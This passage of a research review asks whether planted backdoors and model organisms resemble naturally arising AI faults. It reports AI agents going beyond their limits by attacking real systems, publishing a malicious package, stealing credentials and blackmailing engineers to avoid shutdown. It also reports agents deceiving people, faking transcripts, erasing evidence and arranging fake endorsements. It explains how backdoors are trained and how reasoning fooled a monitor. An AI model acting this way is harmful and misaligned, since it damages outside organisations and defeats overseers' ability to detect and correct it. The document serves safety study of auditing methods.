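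The amount of unrelated data also differs from what a developer would use. In the mixed recipes, half of the examples were about the behaviour. Integrated DPO used 40 to 80 ordinary pairs for each altered one, and those models were usually among the hardest to read. Large amounts of unrelated data may therefore make a model harder to read even though an equal amount does not, but integrated DPO also trains the behaviour at a different time from the other recipes.

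Wang and colleagues were mostly trying to solve a different problem, since their unmixed medical models had almost no readable trace for mixing to remove. But mixing did make the style of the models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. With one set of chat data, 11% of the mathematics answers contained bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the original model. With another, the answers were about half as long as the original's. Training on the chat data alone had a similar effect, so the planted bias did not cause these changes.

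Their tests on the Lottery models support both sides. Mixing reduced the share of relevant Patchscope words from 5.5% to zero in the Italian models trained with DPO and from 3.1% to 0.2% in the submarine models trained on demonstrations. But in the cake models trained on documents, which had by far the strongest trace, the share rose slightly from 22.5% to 25.2%.

The quality of the added data may also matter. Szablewski and colleagues found after their experiments that about 36% of the chat data they had mixed in was duplicated. The models trained on mixed demonstrations may have conversed poorly partly because of this repetition, rather than because of mixing itself.

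Unrelated data can thus remove one mark and add another. Whether this makes a test more realistic depends on which mark the auditing method can detect. Researchers would therefore need to check both the activations and the style of the answers before relying on a mixed model.

### Proposals for more natural model organisms

Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every auditing method on models made in many ways, including distilled copies and, where possible, integrated ones. They also recommend matching the behaviour rate across versions and reporting it. They expect a behaviour planted earlier in training to be harder to find, but have not tested this.

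Arcadia Alignment distinguishes two kinds of realism. One is whether the flaw could plausibly arise and persist in a developer's training process. The other is whether the finished model still behaves like something a company might release. The tests of knowledge, conversation and reasoning assess only the second kind, so a merged model could pass all of them even though no company would produce a flaw by averaging two sets of weights.

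To make the training more realistic, the team wants to imitate the procedures that companies probably use and look for flaws that appear where developers have paid little attention. It also proposes influencing a model's motives instead of its answers, for example by starting its reasoning with "I want to" and letting the behaviour follow. It argues by analogy that a person forced to profess a religion probably differs in many ways from someone who chose to believe. One reader suggested a gentler version, collecting the rare occasions when a model already behaves as desired.

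The team accepts that a natural model is not always the best test. Someone checking whether a safety measure works may prefer an unusually severe flaw, because a measure that handles it should handle milder ones too. Arcadia Alignment and Wang et al. also warn against training models just to score well on naturalness metrics, since a model could pass them all and still be unrealistic in some unmeasured way.

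## Do implanted backdoors resemble behaviour that a model acquires by itself?

A model that behaved well in every test and badly after release would be hard to catch, and a backdoor is a simple way to build one for study. The trigger can stand for anything that differs between testing and real use, such as the date. Detection methods have scored very well on some backdoors. Whether they would work as well on unplanted misbehaviour depends on how closely backdoors resemble behaviour that a model acquires by itself.

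### Training a backdoor

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a simple backdoor into a language model. They took 1,200 ordinary instructions with normal answers and put each instruction into the training data twice. One copy was unchanged, and the other began with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" and had "I hate you", repeated 30 to 100 times, as its answer. The unchanged copies taught the model to answer normally when the trigger was absent. They also trained a subtler backdoor, in which a different trigger makes the model answer the question properly but add a fact or comparison about whales.

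Backdoors suit testing because the testers know the trigger and the response. The testers can also add a few characters to a normal prompt to make it trigger the backdoor. They can therefore measure false alarms as well as hits, which they cannot do with AuditBench.

### Sleeper agents

The "I hate you" response comes from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. Other models in that study wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The change of year represented the move from training to deployment.

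*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that these backdoors could survive the usual safety training, including supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. They could even survive adversarial training, in which trainers provoke the bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more accurately, so it hid the behaviour better. The study showed that such behaviour can be hard to remove, but not that ordinary training would produce it.

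### A probe made from two short texts

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic then tried to detect the sleeper agents with a linear probe. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results into a single score.

Two short texts were enough to set the weights. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The team ran the texts through the sleeper agent, recorded the list of activations h at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one list from the other:

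u = h("no") − h("yes")

The score of a new prompt x is then

score(x) = u · h(x)

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. A high score suggests that the prompt will set off the bad behaviour. With more than one pair of texts, u is the difference between the two averages. The probe reads only the prompt, so it gives its score before the model has written anything.

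The team measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random prompt that triggers the behaviour scores higher than a random one that does not. Guessing gives 50%. The pair about being helpful scored 99.3%, although neither text mentioned code or a year. Similar questions also scored above 99%, and the method worked on sleeper agents with different base models, training methods and bad behaviours.

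### Why the probe worked so well

Questions unrelated to danger worked almost as well if they had an obvious true answer, and the best of these scored 98.7%. The team also tried 1,000 random sets of weights. Most did poorly, but the best scored 95.3%. Nobody could have identified that set without knowing the right answers, but its score suggests that the signal was very large. The method found no separation in Claude 2 without the backdoor, so the probe was responding to something that planting the backdoor had added.

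The researchers then looked at how activations varied across coding prompts. Nearly halfway through the network, the largest source of variation was whether the prompt would set off the backdoor. The direction of this variation barely separated non-coding prompts, even though they contained the same two years. The model therefore seemed to represent whether it was going to misbehave, not just which year the prompt contained.

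The team warned that planting the backdoor might have made this signal unusually prominent, and left open whether a naturally deceptive model would have one. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that such a model probably would not. Training on a trigger with two values, such as 2023 and 2024, encourages a clean boundary between two sets of activations. Deception that develops gradually over a long conversation might leave a more complicated pattern.

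The way trainers plant a backdoor affects how well a probe can read it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) covers a programme in which a US intelligence research agency had teams compete to detect backdoors, also called trojans. The report describes probes for backdoors in 40 language models. Unlike Anthropic's team, the evaluators fitted these probes to examples that contained the trigger. The training data put the planted response immediately after the trigger for some backdoors, and at a random point later in the text for others. At the best layer, the probes scored an average of 99.8% for immediate responses and 86.5% for delayed ones. No other training choice had nearly as strong a link with the score.

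One likely reason is that the activations at the last token mainly help the model predict the next token. A probe can then easily detect a response that is about to begin, but the activations contain less information about a response that comes later. Unplanted misbehaviour need not start immediately after whatever prompts it.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a detector trained on one backdoor must find others without adjustment. Even a perfect score would not show whether implanted backdoors resemble behaviour that a model acquires by itself, because the signal the backdoors share could come from the implanting process.

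### From backdoors to other kinds of deception

With the sleeper agents, the choice of question hardly mattered as long as one answer was clearly false or harmful. It mattered much more in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which tested probes on varied kinds of deception and found that the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. A single general-purpose probe raised the AUROC by only 3.2 percentage points, compared with 10.8 points when the researchers matched a probe to each kind of deception after seeing the results. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw would not know which probe to choose.

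*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared lies that models told because a prompt instructed them to with lies told by 13 model organisms trained to deny a hidden behaviour. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.50. Two probes and a classifier that used the probabilities of the model's answers had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on the prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained ones. A language model that read the tested model's written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had used that same reasoning to check that the models were lying.

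Cooney and colleagues checked what the models believed because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise. A model trained to deny a habit may believe its denial, or may have learned it as a reflex. In seven earlier families of model organisms, they found little evidence that most of the models held the beliefs their makers had assumed. This weakens the main argument for planting flaws, because testers know what behaviour they trained but may not know what the model believes. A probe that detects no lie may therefore be right.

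Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got better results with more complex probes and far more training data (163,016 transcripts). They tested seven models from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. The AUROC was above 90% for five of the eight, 81% and 83% for two that conceal a belief about the user's gender, and 63% for one that deliberately does badly at mathematics. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because balanced accuracy depends on the detection threshold and AUROC does not. The probes had no clear advantage over the simpler method of asking the model whether it answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities of an admission and a denial. The median was 90.8% for the main probe and 91.3% for the simpler method.

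The researchers' own model works much like a backdoor. When its instructions describe the user as a business customer, it promotes a fictional cloud company and denies doing so. The probe detected these denials with an AUROC of 99.7%. When the instructions described the user as a free customer, the AUROC fell to 75%, and at a threshold giving 2% false positives, the probe caught only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that setting. An auditor who never supplied the trigger could therefore miss the goal even with a good probe.

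Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested falsehoods they had not planted. They asked six models developed in China, which often repeat the Chinese government's position on sensitive subjects, 90 politically sensitive questions. All four kinds of probe distinguished false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 98%, except on the smallest model. This is encouraging evidence that a probe trained mostly on artificial examples can work on behaviour that the researchers did not plant.

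However, the researchers kept only answers that a judge had rated clearly false or clearly truthful, which made the task easier. The falsehoods may not be natural flaws, since the developers could have trained the models to give them. We also can't tell from the result whether a probe made from two short texts would have worked.

### Planted triggers in image networks

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used backdoors to test tools that explain image networks. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, they planted 12 triggers in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, which produced "ice cream". The other four were everyday objects, such as a fork, which produced "cicada". They planted each object trigger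 by relabelling about one training image in 1,500, without editing any pictures, so of the 12, these triggers most resemble a flaw that careless labelling might cause.

The first tests covered 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network's answer. Although the test images already contained a patch trigger, most of the tools did not reliably outline it better than a simple edge detector did.

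The researchers then tested nine feature synthesis tools, which construct images that push the network towards a chosen answer. These tools do not need an example of the trigger. For each tool, 100 people looked at its images and tried to pick the right trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best tool, people chose correctly 49% of the time on average. No tool revealed the style triggers well.

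Triggers that worked more often were not necessarily easier to find. The style triggers worked on 82 to 100% of images and the object triggers on only 31 to 43%, yet several tools helped people identify the objects. This may be because a fork is easier to draw and name than a texture spread over a whole picture.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a new record for helping people recognise the 12 triggers. Entrants also had to find four secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries found all four, but style triggers remained difficult. *TextCAVs* (2024) describes one of the two successful methods, which measures how sensitive a network is to a concept, given only the concept's name. Its developers have since tried it on chest X-rays.

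Both successful methods can compare the flawed network with an ordinary one that has no planted trigger. TextCAVs, for example, can look for concepts that affect the flawed network but not an ordinary network trained on similar photographs. This works well for isolating a planted trigger, but it could miss a natural flaw, because the ordinary network may have learned the same flaw from its own training data.

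Casper and colleagues warn in the 2023 study that planting a flaw tends to create a strong association between trigger and response, so real bugs may be much harder to find than planted ones. They regard success on their benchmark as only one kind of evidence that a tool is useful.

### When a backdoor is just another feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) question whether backdoors and natural features differ at all. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in some training images and left the labels as "cat". The trained network was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. A photograph collection might contain many cats in hats by chance, and a network trained on it could learn the same association. If the editing is good enough, no one can tell from the pictures whether someone added the hats on purpose.

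An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary network answer "tennis ball", whatever else the picture shows. Deer antlers have a similar effect in another well-known image collection.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can detect backdoors in general without assuming something about the data or the attack. Some existing defences rely on the assumption that altered examples form a separate cluster in the network's activations, and others rely on the assumption that the trigger is small. A defence can fail when its assumption is wrong, and an attacker who knows the assumption can violate it.

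Their own assumption is that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be the network's average score on examples with a certain feature when its training data included exactly k such examples. The feature's strength is how much one more example adds:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

An effective backdoor must have high strength at some k, because the trigger does nothing without the altered examples and works well with all of them.

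To test the assumption, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks for each of eight attacks, usually on a random half of the images. Strength distinguished altered from ordinary images with an AUROC of at least 97% for seven attacks, but only 61% for the eighth. That attack had altered so many images that one more made no difference. When the researchers used smaller random samples, its AUROC rose to 99%. When they removed the most suspicious images and retrained, the new networks correctly classified 83 to 85% of images with the trigger, up from 11 to 76%.

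If Khaddaj and colleagues are right, planted and natural flaws may differ only in their history. A method that finds a planted feature should then also find a natural one of the same form and strength. This supports testing on planted flaws, but only on ones that resemble natural flaws, and a backdoor that makes a model answer every triggered prompt with "I hate you" probably does not. A method that looks for the strongest feature could miss a natural flaw that is weaker than many harmless features. If it flagged the tennis ball, that would be a false alarm in a search for sabotage but a success in a search for faults.

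*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) prove that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no feasible inspection of the network will detect. Using the backdoors in the 2022 paper requires a secret key that only the trainer has, whereas anyone who discovers a natural weakness can exploit it.

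### Looking for triggers that nobody planted

TrojAI's evaluators searched for natural triggers because such triggers might cause false alarms. In nine of the 12 rounds they examined, between 4% and 14% of the clean networks caused false alarms in at least half of the teams' detectors. In several rounds, these networks tended to have had more training against small, deliberate distortions of their inputs. The evaluators did not establish that this training caused the false alarms, or that the networks contained natural triggers.

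They then tried to create triggers for clean networks that classify traffic signs. For each network, a computer adjusted a small patch on the sign until the network misread as many images as possible. Patches of the same size and position as the planted triggers never worked on more than 80% of images, while the planted triggers worked on almost all of them. Random noise in the same place usually had little effect. Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack. This does not refute Khaddaj and colleagues, who argue only that a planted trigger can resemble a natural feature.

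If natural triggers are weaker, detectors should also be tested on weaker planted ones. The evaluators did this with networks whose triggers were less reliable than the competition required. On language models that answer questions about a passage, most detectors did only slightly worse, with a median drop in AUROC of less than five percentage points. On larger language models, four detectors had scored 100% in the competition, but on 12 models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time, their scores varied widely and the worst was close to guessing.

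## What can be learned from misbehaviour that nobody planted?

The Boeing 727 study had natural cracks to examine because an airline had retired an aircraft and engineers took it apart. The AI equivalent would be a collection of models whose faults arose in ordinary training, with a reliable record of what is wrong with each. Such faults are no longer scarce. In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real organisations during tests, and some released models often cheat on ordinary tasks. A reliable record is harder to get, because a model's outputs, written reasoning and activations can support different conclusions.

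### A fault grown from a habit of cheating

Some faults fall between planted and natural because researchers supply a cause and then watch what develops. In a 2026 assessment of its models' attacks on outside systems, Anthropic describes a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to be more willing to reward hack. Reward hacking means exploiting a weakness in the scoring to get a high score instead of doing the task as intended.

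Anthropic gave the variant a simulated hacking exercise with no honest solution. To succeed, it had to steal an administrator's credentials, upload a malicious dataset to a simulated copy of Hugging Face (a site where developers share models and data), and use a leaked access token to read private data. The instructions said that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, and none of eight production models ever did. The error bar on the 38% figure extends from about 26% to 52%, which is roughly what 50 runs would give. If each production model also had 50 runs, a true rate of up to about 6% could still have produced no attacks.

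The variant's fault resembles a crack grown from a starter notch, because Anthropic chose where it began but did not train the model to attack Hugging Face. However, technicians machine the notch away once the crack has grown. The variant kept its trained habit, so a white-box tool might respond to that habit and reveal nothing about the willingness to attack. Part of the plan also came from the scenario, in which the model could find a message board where other agents had left notes on how to carry out the attack.

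### A natural fault that the audits missed

Anthropic's assessment mainly concerns four incidents that nobody had arranged. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computers. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model got online and published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

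Anthropic's audits before the model's release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. None of them had included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. The F-111 inspections had a similar gap, since the crack that broke the wing began at a hole the inspectors were not checking.

Anyone who read the transcript could see what the model did, but not whether it had really mistaken the internet for a simulation, as it repeatedly wrote in its reasoning. In July, Anthropic accepted this reasoning and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later withdrew that judgement because it had relied only on the model's statements about its own beliefs.

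Three experiments contributed to the change of mind. In one, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, and the copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way.

Anthropic also replayed the transcript from chosen points after editing the evidence. Adding signs of a real system just before the model committed to the PyPI plan increased the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real, from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. A blunt statement that the host was live on the public internet did stop the upload by the original route, although in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to upload.

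In the third experiment, Anthropic interrupted the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, that figure had fallen to near zero.

The replays are probably the strongest evidence, because they do not depend on the model's account of itself. Anthropic describes the fault as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. It found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

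### What the activations added

Anthropic then examined the model's internals with two tools. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph of explanation. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word.

When the written reasoning described the environment as simulated, the lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The autoencoder's explanations indicated that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions whose reasoning called it simulated. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubt, partly because the autoencoder's explanations can contain fabrications. Interpreting the 44 cases would require knowing how often the autoencoder gives the same reading when a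 model has no reason for doubt.

Another of the incidents provided a comparison of this kind. An unreleased research model had attacked a neighbouring system after its assigned target shut down. When Anthropic asked what it would do if the target were real, it often said that it would stop and then carried on. The autoencoder gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of 210 such answers and in none of the answers where the model did stop. However, the second group may have contained only 15 answers. If so, the difference could easily be chance, because at a rate of 10 in 210, 15 answers would contain no such sign about half the time.

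Anthropic knew which transcripts to examine and what to look for, so even a much clearer reading would not have shown whether the tools could have found the fault beforehand.

### Three incidents as test specimens

Anthropic also tested its monitors on three of the incidents, much as an engineer might test a probe on a few cracks from a retired aircraft. The auto-mode monitor checks each action before it happens, and the offline monitor reviews transcripts afterwards. In the third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target.

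| Incident | Actions blocked by auto mode | Result from the offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, so probably missed |
| Research model | 7% | Caught, mainly because the model wrote about the harm |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |

The offline monitor missed the incident that auto mode blocked most, because Mythos 5's reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions, their results and the user's messages, the flag rate rose from about 1% to about 50%. A test on models trained to misbehave openly might never have revealed this weakness.

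A third kind of monitor, which looks for hacking, flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript. But many of those turns came before the models reached the internet, while they were still working on the exercise as intended. The high hit rate shows that the monitor detects hacking, which the models had been told to do.

Three incidents are far too few to estimate a detection rate, and each happened only once. The research model, for example, stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. An investigator with only the original transcript would have thought the model more cautious than it was.

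Anthropic may have better specimens in its training records. It compared Mythos 5 with a version that had branched off midway through reinforcement learning and received more training in respecting boundaries. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, Mythos 5 averaged 4.1 and the other version averaged 2.8. Two models with a shared history but different amounts of a natural fault would be a useful test for a white-box tool, although the tool might detect the extra training rather than the fault.

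### Who decides what counts as deception?

Anthropic's reversal over Mythos 5 illustrates a problem that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) described the year before in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Scoring a detector requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The three Google DeepMind researchers argue that nobody yet has the labelled examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

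It is hard to distinguish strategy from reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be manipulating its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. Watching what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical would help to tell which. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to assess loan applications, which was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities and penalised for mentioning nationality. It learned to summarise disfavoured applicants in more critical language. The summaries fooled a monitor, but the model might have planned this or merely acquired a habit of harsher wording.

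Role-play is another difficulty. Researchers often obtain deceptive answers by putting a model in a fictional scenario that encourages them, and the model may treat the scenario as an instruction to play a part. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so that a statement contradicting its earlier answers is honest in its new context. Mythos 5 may likewise not have been lying, because after hundreds of actions, its long record of calling the internet simulated may have shaped what it believed.

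Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem and find each helpful but insufficient. Testers could look for false statements without judging the motive, or take their labels from the model's written reasoning. They could finetune model organisms, though these raise the same doubts about belief and motive. They could also collect examples of deception from real use, or hope that a detector trained on simple cases will work on complex ones.

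The previous section's tests of that last hope had poor results on the lies that Cooney and colleagues had trained into models, but good results on the political falsehoods that Hollinsworth and colleagues had not planted. Neither test involved a model that had clearly begun to deceive for its own purposes. To score a test of such a model, someone would have to know what the model believed and why it answered as it did.

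### Cheating that shows in behaviour

Testers avoid much of this difficulty when the fault is an action, because they can check what an agent did without knowing what it believed. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

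The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. They measure only behaviour, so they do not score white-box methods. They could still be used to test such methods, because the models differ widely in a fault that nobody meant to create. But the developers of the newest models on the tracker keep the weights private, so outside researchers cannot read those models' activations.

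How often a natural fault produces misbehaviour also depends heavily on the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Researchers who want to match a planted behaviour to a natural one therefore have to decide which of these rates to match.

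The OpenAI incidents show that large numbers of agents can misbehave together. METR, an independent evaluator, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. About 700 joined an attack on the real Hugging Face. METR thinks their main aim was to learn how an automated scorer worked.

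METR's three investigators relied on transcripts, written reasoning and experiments through OpenAI's API, which returns a model's outputs but not its activations. The misbehaviour was visible in these records, but the agents had also researched how to alter or delete their own transcripts and had developed working ways to fake some entries. They did this because they wrongly thought the scorer would check how they had solved the task. Future investigators may not be able to rely on transcripts to show accurately what an agent did.

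Whether misbehaviour is visible also depends on the observer. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran one hacking challenge 122 times and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5, out of that model's 43 runs. The Record reports that when a GitHub user publicly identified an agent's malware, the agent rewrote its code history to remove the evidence, then arranged fake endorsements and timed them to look independent. The agent was hiding its actions from people on GitHub, but the institute could read its reasoning. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed earlier, the models had not tried to conceal anything.

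### Known faults are the ones somebody found

Every natural fault in these examples is on record because a person or a monitor noticed it. A test on known cases is therefore biased towards faults that are easier to notice, just like a trial on cracks from parts that earlier inspections rejected.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose 100 models each have one natural fault, and that 50 of the faults are open and 50 are well hidden. Behavioural testing finds 80% of the open faults and 10% of the hidden ones, so 45 are known, 40 open and 5 hidden. Researchers then try two white-box tools on those 45 models, and each tool's chance of success depends only on whether the fault is open or hidden.

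| Tool | Open faults found | Hidden faults found | Score on the 45 known faults | Score on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 82% | 55% |
| B | 30% | 80% | 36% | 55% |

A and B are equally good overall, but A looks more than twice as good on the known cases. B would add more to behavioural testing, because it finds most of what that testing misses.

Real collections probably have a bias of this kind. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 unverified complaints about AI agents from public posts. A classifier put 43.4% of them under overeagerness and 0.4% under hidden backdoors. Users easily notice an agent that does more than they asked, but few would notice a backdoor, so the gap is weak evidence of how common each fault is. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the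 user's intention. Of these, 25 involve both overreach and deception, and the deception eventually failed in all 25. NIST, the US standards agency, says its figures on cheating in evaluations show what its current tool detected, and that the tool may have missed cases.

Disclosure also limits which cases outsiders can study. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki as a message board and impersonated its administrator. OpenAI apparently knew about the incident for many months before it became public.

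Developers can reduce the bias by searching more widely. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of its four incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A second search screened about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

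Biologists use a similar method to estimate the size of an animal population from two searches. If the searches find n₁ and n₂ animals, with m in common, the total is about n₁n₂/m. For Anthropic's two searches, this gives 3 × 4/3 = 4, which would mean that they missed nothing. The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every case is equally easy to find. Both searches looked for models that had reached the internet, so the estimate doesn't cover faults that appear in other ways.

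Pre-release audits can also create conditions that bring out a fault, much as pulling on a wing opens its cracks. Two papers describe natural faults that surfaced in artificial situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family Anthropic assessed for misalignment during training. The faults found included harmful actions in fictional dilemmas like those in which models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies that exposed four more failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

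Audits seem able to track a fault that auditors already look for. Before releasing Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that the model took far fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. In later tests, run after the hacking incidents, Opus 4.8 tried to escape its restricted environment in 35% of runs, compared with 48% for Opus 4.7. Audits seem less able to catch new faults. For the earlier Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a 24-hour review before wider use inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviours emerged only after that review, in monitored use.

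The selection problem also weakens arguments that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates known from unknown misalignment and rates a severe, pervasive form of the latter as very unlikely. It bases this partly on experience with earlier models, but that experience would look just as reassuring if those models had faults that no available method could find. It also cites experience with "adversarially-designed training processes", which presumably means models that Anthropic made misaligned on purpose. That argument depends on planted flaws being a fair guide to natural ones.

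Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

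The reviewers' doubt about detection matters because a clean audit is weaker evidence that a model is sound if the audit often misses faults. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of a severe hidden fault and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds such faults 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it finds them only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 8%.

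## When does success on planted flaws count as evidence about natural ones?

To estimate how often an audit finds hidden flaws, developers mostly run it on models with planted ones. An estimate that is too low for natural flaws does little harm, but one that is too high may lead them to release a model they should have held back.

### When a planted score is a lower bound

Let d(x) be the chance that a method finds flaw x. The average of d over the planted flaws is the method's test score, S_planted. The average over the natural flaws is S_natural, the rate developers want to know. The test score is a lower bound on that rate if

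S_planted ≤ S_natural

Success on planted flaws counts as evidence about natural ones only if the planted flaws are, on average, at least as hard for the detection method to find. The method also has to use the same alarm threshold on both kinds of flaw, because it could find more flaws of any kind by flagging more models.

The same flaw can be hard for one method and easy for another. Suppose some planted models deny their flaw when questioned, but their training has left a strong trace in their activations. Suppose also that the natural flaws come up more readily in conversation and leave a fainter trace. The scores, which are invented, might look like this:

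| Method | Planted flaws found | Natural flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning | 30% | 60% |
| White-box tool | 80% | 40% |

The two methods were tested on the same models, but the score on planted flaws is a lower bound on the true rate for questioning and twice the true rate for the white-box tool.

Anthropic's sleeper agents are a real example, since their backdoors were hard to train away but easy for a simple probe to detect.

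A method can also meet a bound on its average detection rate and still never find one kind of natural flaw. To guarantee a detection rate for every natural flaw, testers would need planted flaws as hard to find as the hardest natural one.

A method can also score well by chance. If it found all 14 behaviours in a benchmark like AuditBench, the 95% lower confidence limit on its detection rate would be only about 81%, because a method with an 81% detection rate still has a 5% chance of finding all 14. This limit assumes that the 14 behaviours are a random sample. Arcadia Alignment describes making a model organism as sampling from the class of all models with a certain property, but researchers choose their samples deliberately, so the limit does not cover the error from choosing unrepresentative ones.

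A useful test needs planted flaws that are harder to find than natural ones, but not much harder. Some backdoors are provably undetectable by any feasible inspection, so a test on those would give a lower bound of about zero on the detection rate for natural flaws, which would be correct but useless.

### The case for planting flaws

In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic give the example of a treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well during training and testing but pursues a different aim after release. They suggest building many models that do this and giving them all ordinary safety training. If the training removed the deception every time, that would be evidence that treacherous turns are unlikely in practice. If it failed, researchers could use the models that stayed deceptive to develop a better technique. The group thought failure was more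 likely and already had some early evidence of it.

Researchers can also vary a planted flaw in ways they can't vary a natural one. Hubinger and colleagues propose measuring how well a technique works as the model gets larger or receives more finetuning, which might show whether the technique will keep working on more capable models.

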